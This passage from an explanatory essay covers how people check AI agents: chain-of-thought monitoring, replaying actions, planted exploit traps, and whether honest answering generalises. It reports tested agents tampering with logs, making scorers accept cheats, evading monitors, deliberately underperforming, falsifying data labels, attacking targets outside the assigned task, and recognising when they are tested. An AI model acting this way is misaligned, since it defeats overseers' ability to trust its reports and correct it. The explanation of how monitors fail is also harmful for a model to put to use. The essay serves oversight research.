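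AI agents can also target the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents under test tried to tamper with logs and to make a scorer accept cheats.

### Agents that write down some of their reasoning

Unlike the vault's predictor, many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text and alert people if the first model is planning to cheat. This makes tampering easier to catch, provided the first model needs to write down its steps and describes them plainly.

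Developers could easily make this evidence unreliable by penalising an agent whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The agent could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Training would then reward the written reasoning for looking good, as it does the camera's picture in the SmartVault. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training its models against their chains of thought.

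Astra's reasoning is nevertheless harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

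The system card also reports a fall on tests where nobody encouraged evasion. OpenAI attributes it mostly to Astra writing shorter and less informative reasoning, and the gap between the models narrows when Astra writes more. Monitors also did worse with Astra than with Sol when they saw both the reasoning and the actions. They did better with Astra when they saw only the actions, though OpenAI doubts that all of this gain is real.

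OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning, but is quite confident that the model's design is not responsible. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) they worry that other companies might copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

An agent's written reasoning still gives its owner evidence that the vault's owner lacks, but less than it did a few months earlier. OpenAI warns that if later models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

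### Actions that people can replay

Nobody can follow the vault's worst plans, even with a complete list of the commands. An agent's individual actions are usually much simpler, such as opening a file or changing a line of code. People can go through them in order, and can often restore a copy of the computer to its earlier state and run the commands again. Huang and colleagues also reran finished submissions on data held back from the agents, and looked for a large gap between the new scores and the original ones.

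Replaying an agent's work makes tampering easier to catch and lets developers discourage the kinds they recognise. But it happens after the agent has acted, whereas the vault's judges rate a plan beforehand. The person replaying the work can undo a change to a file, but can't take back an email or a payment.

Some researchers plant weaknesses in the test environment. Because they know what exploiting each weakness looks like, software can detect it, and nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 programming environments. Like ARC's staged thefts, though, the traps cover only tricks that a person has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which uses planted weaknesses in 21 games, reports that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another.

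Reviewers can also follow every step and still not know whether the result is honest. Suppose an agent drops 12 unusual patients from a medical dataset before calculating the effect of a drug. The command is simple, but dropping the patients might be a sound correction or a way to get the desired answer. Huang and colleagues found that some exploits resembled ordinary research choices, and that inspecting the whole record still left a few questions about them unresolved.

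The number of actions also makes an agent's work hard to check. A person who spent one minute on each command would need almost 17 hours to check 1,000 of them. Companies therefore use other models to read the records, as OpenAI does with Astra. People see mainly what those models flag, so they may not follow an agent's work even when it would be easy to understand.

### Whether honest answering will generalise

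Christiano and colleagues described two kinds of optimism among the people they had spoken to. Some thought the problem would be easy, because training on questions that people can answer would be enough or some other technique would reveal what the AI knows. Others accepted that very powerful systems might hide what they know, but thought people could stop at weaker systems, divide the work into parts that people can check, and have those systems help find a lasting solution.

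In their example, AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania, and people can't tell whether it will produce tiny drones designed to kill everyone. Nobody they had spoken to was content to leave this problem unsolved if it arose, so the dispute is about whether it ever will.

Astra provides some of the best current evidence that good behaviour can generalise. OpenAI penalised cheating across many training tasks, then tested whether the models would also avoid it in an unfamiliar situation. It gave them extremely hard security problems and planted a shortcut outside the assigned task. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

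Some evidence also supports using AI systems to help with safety research. According to the system card, the UK's AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging such research unprompted. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

But other tests in the same document show that Astra doesn't always behave well. When the Institute gave it difficult security tasks in a simulation, it attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. The figure fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour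 it found to be substantial evidence in either direction.

METR had raised a similar concern before Astra's release. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults than Sol, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra does show fewer faults, and it is also harder to monitor. OpenAI says Astra shows fewer faults because it is better aligned, and one of its checks supports this. OpenAI simulated its employees' programming work and excluded every case where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. In the remaining cases, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This check can't exclude cases where a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

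A deeper limit of all these tests is that their graders could recognise the misbehaviour they were looking for. A model that had learned to avoid whatever graders recognise as cheating would score as well as one that had learned not to cheat. The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training for the same reason.

Those who expect honesty to fail as AI systems surpass human understanding can cite a formal version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). The paper defines a truthful agent as one that says what is true, and an honest agent as one that says what it believes. A sufficiently capable agent that knows enough about its surroundings will be truthful whenever it is honest, which suggests rewarding true answers in the hope of getting honesty. But an agent trained this way may still be dishonest in situations outside its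 training. The argument shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it would.

The best practical evidence on this side is that monitoring has become less effective. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have become about ten times longer. These results show that one way of checking a model can weaken as the model becomes more capable. They don't show Astra knowingly giving false answers about matters beyond human understanding, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that without a way to establish the truth.

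The optimists currently have better evidence about tasks that people can check, but neither side has direct evidence about tasks that people can't check. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that simple methods might well work for a time. They suggested that these methods might fail later on real models, which are messier than the tidy ones in their examples. As an illustration, a method that fails on tidy models above a billion parameters might work on messy ones until they reach a trillion, and it would have an excellent record on the messy models tested before then.
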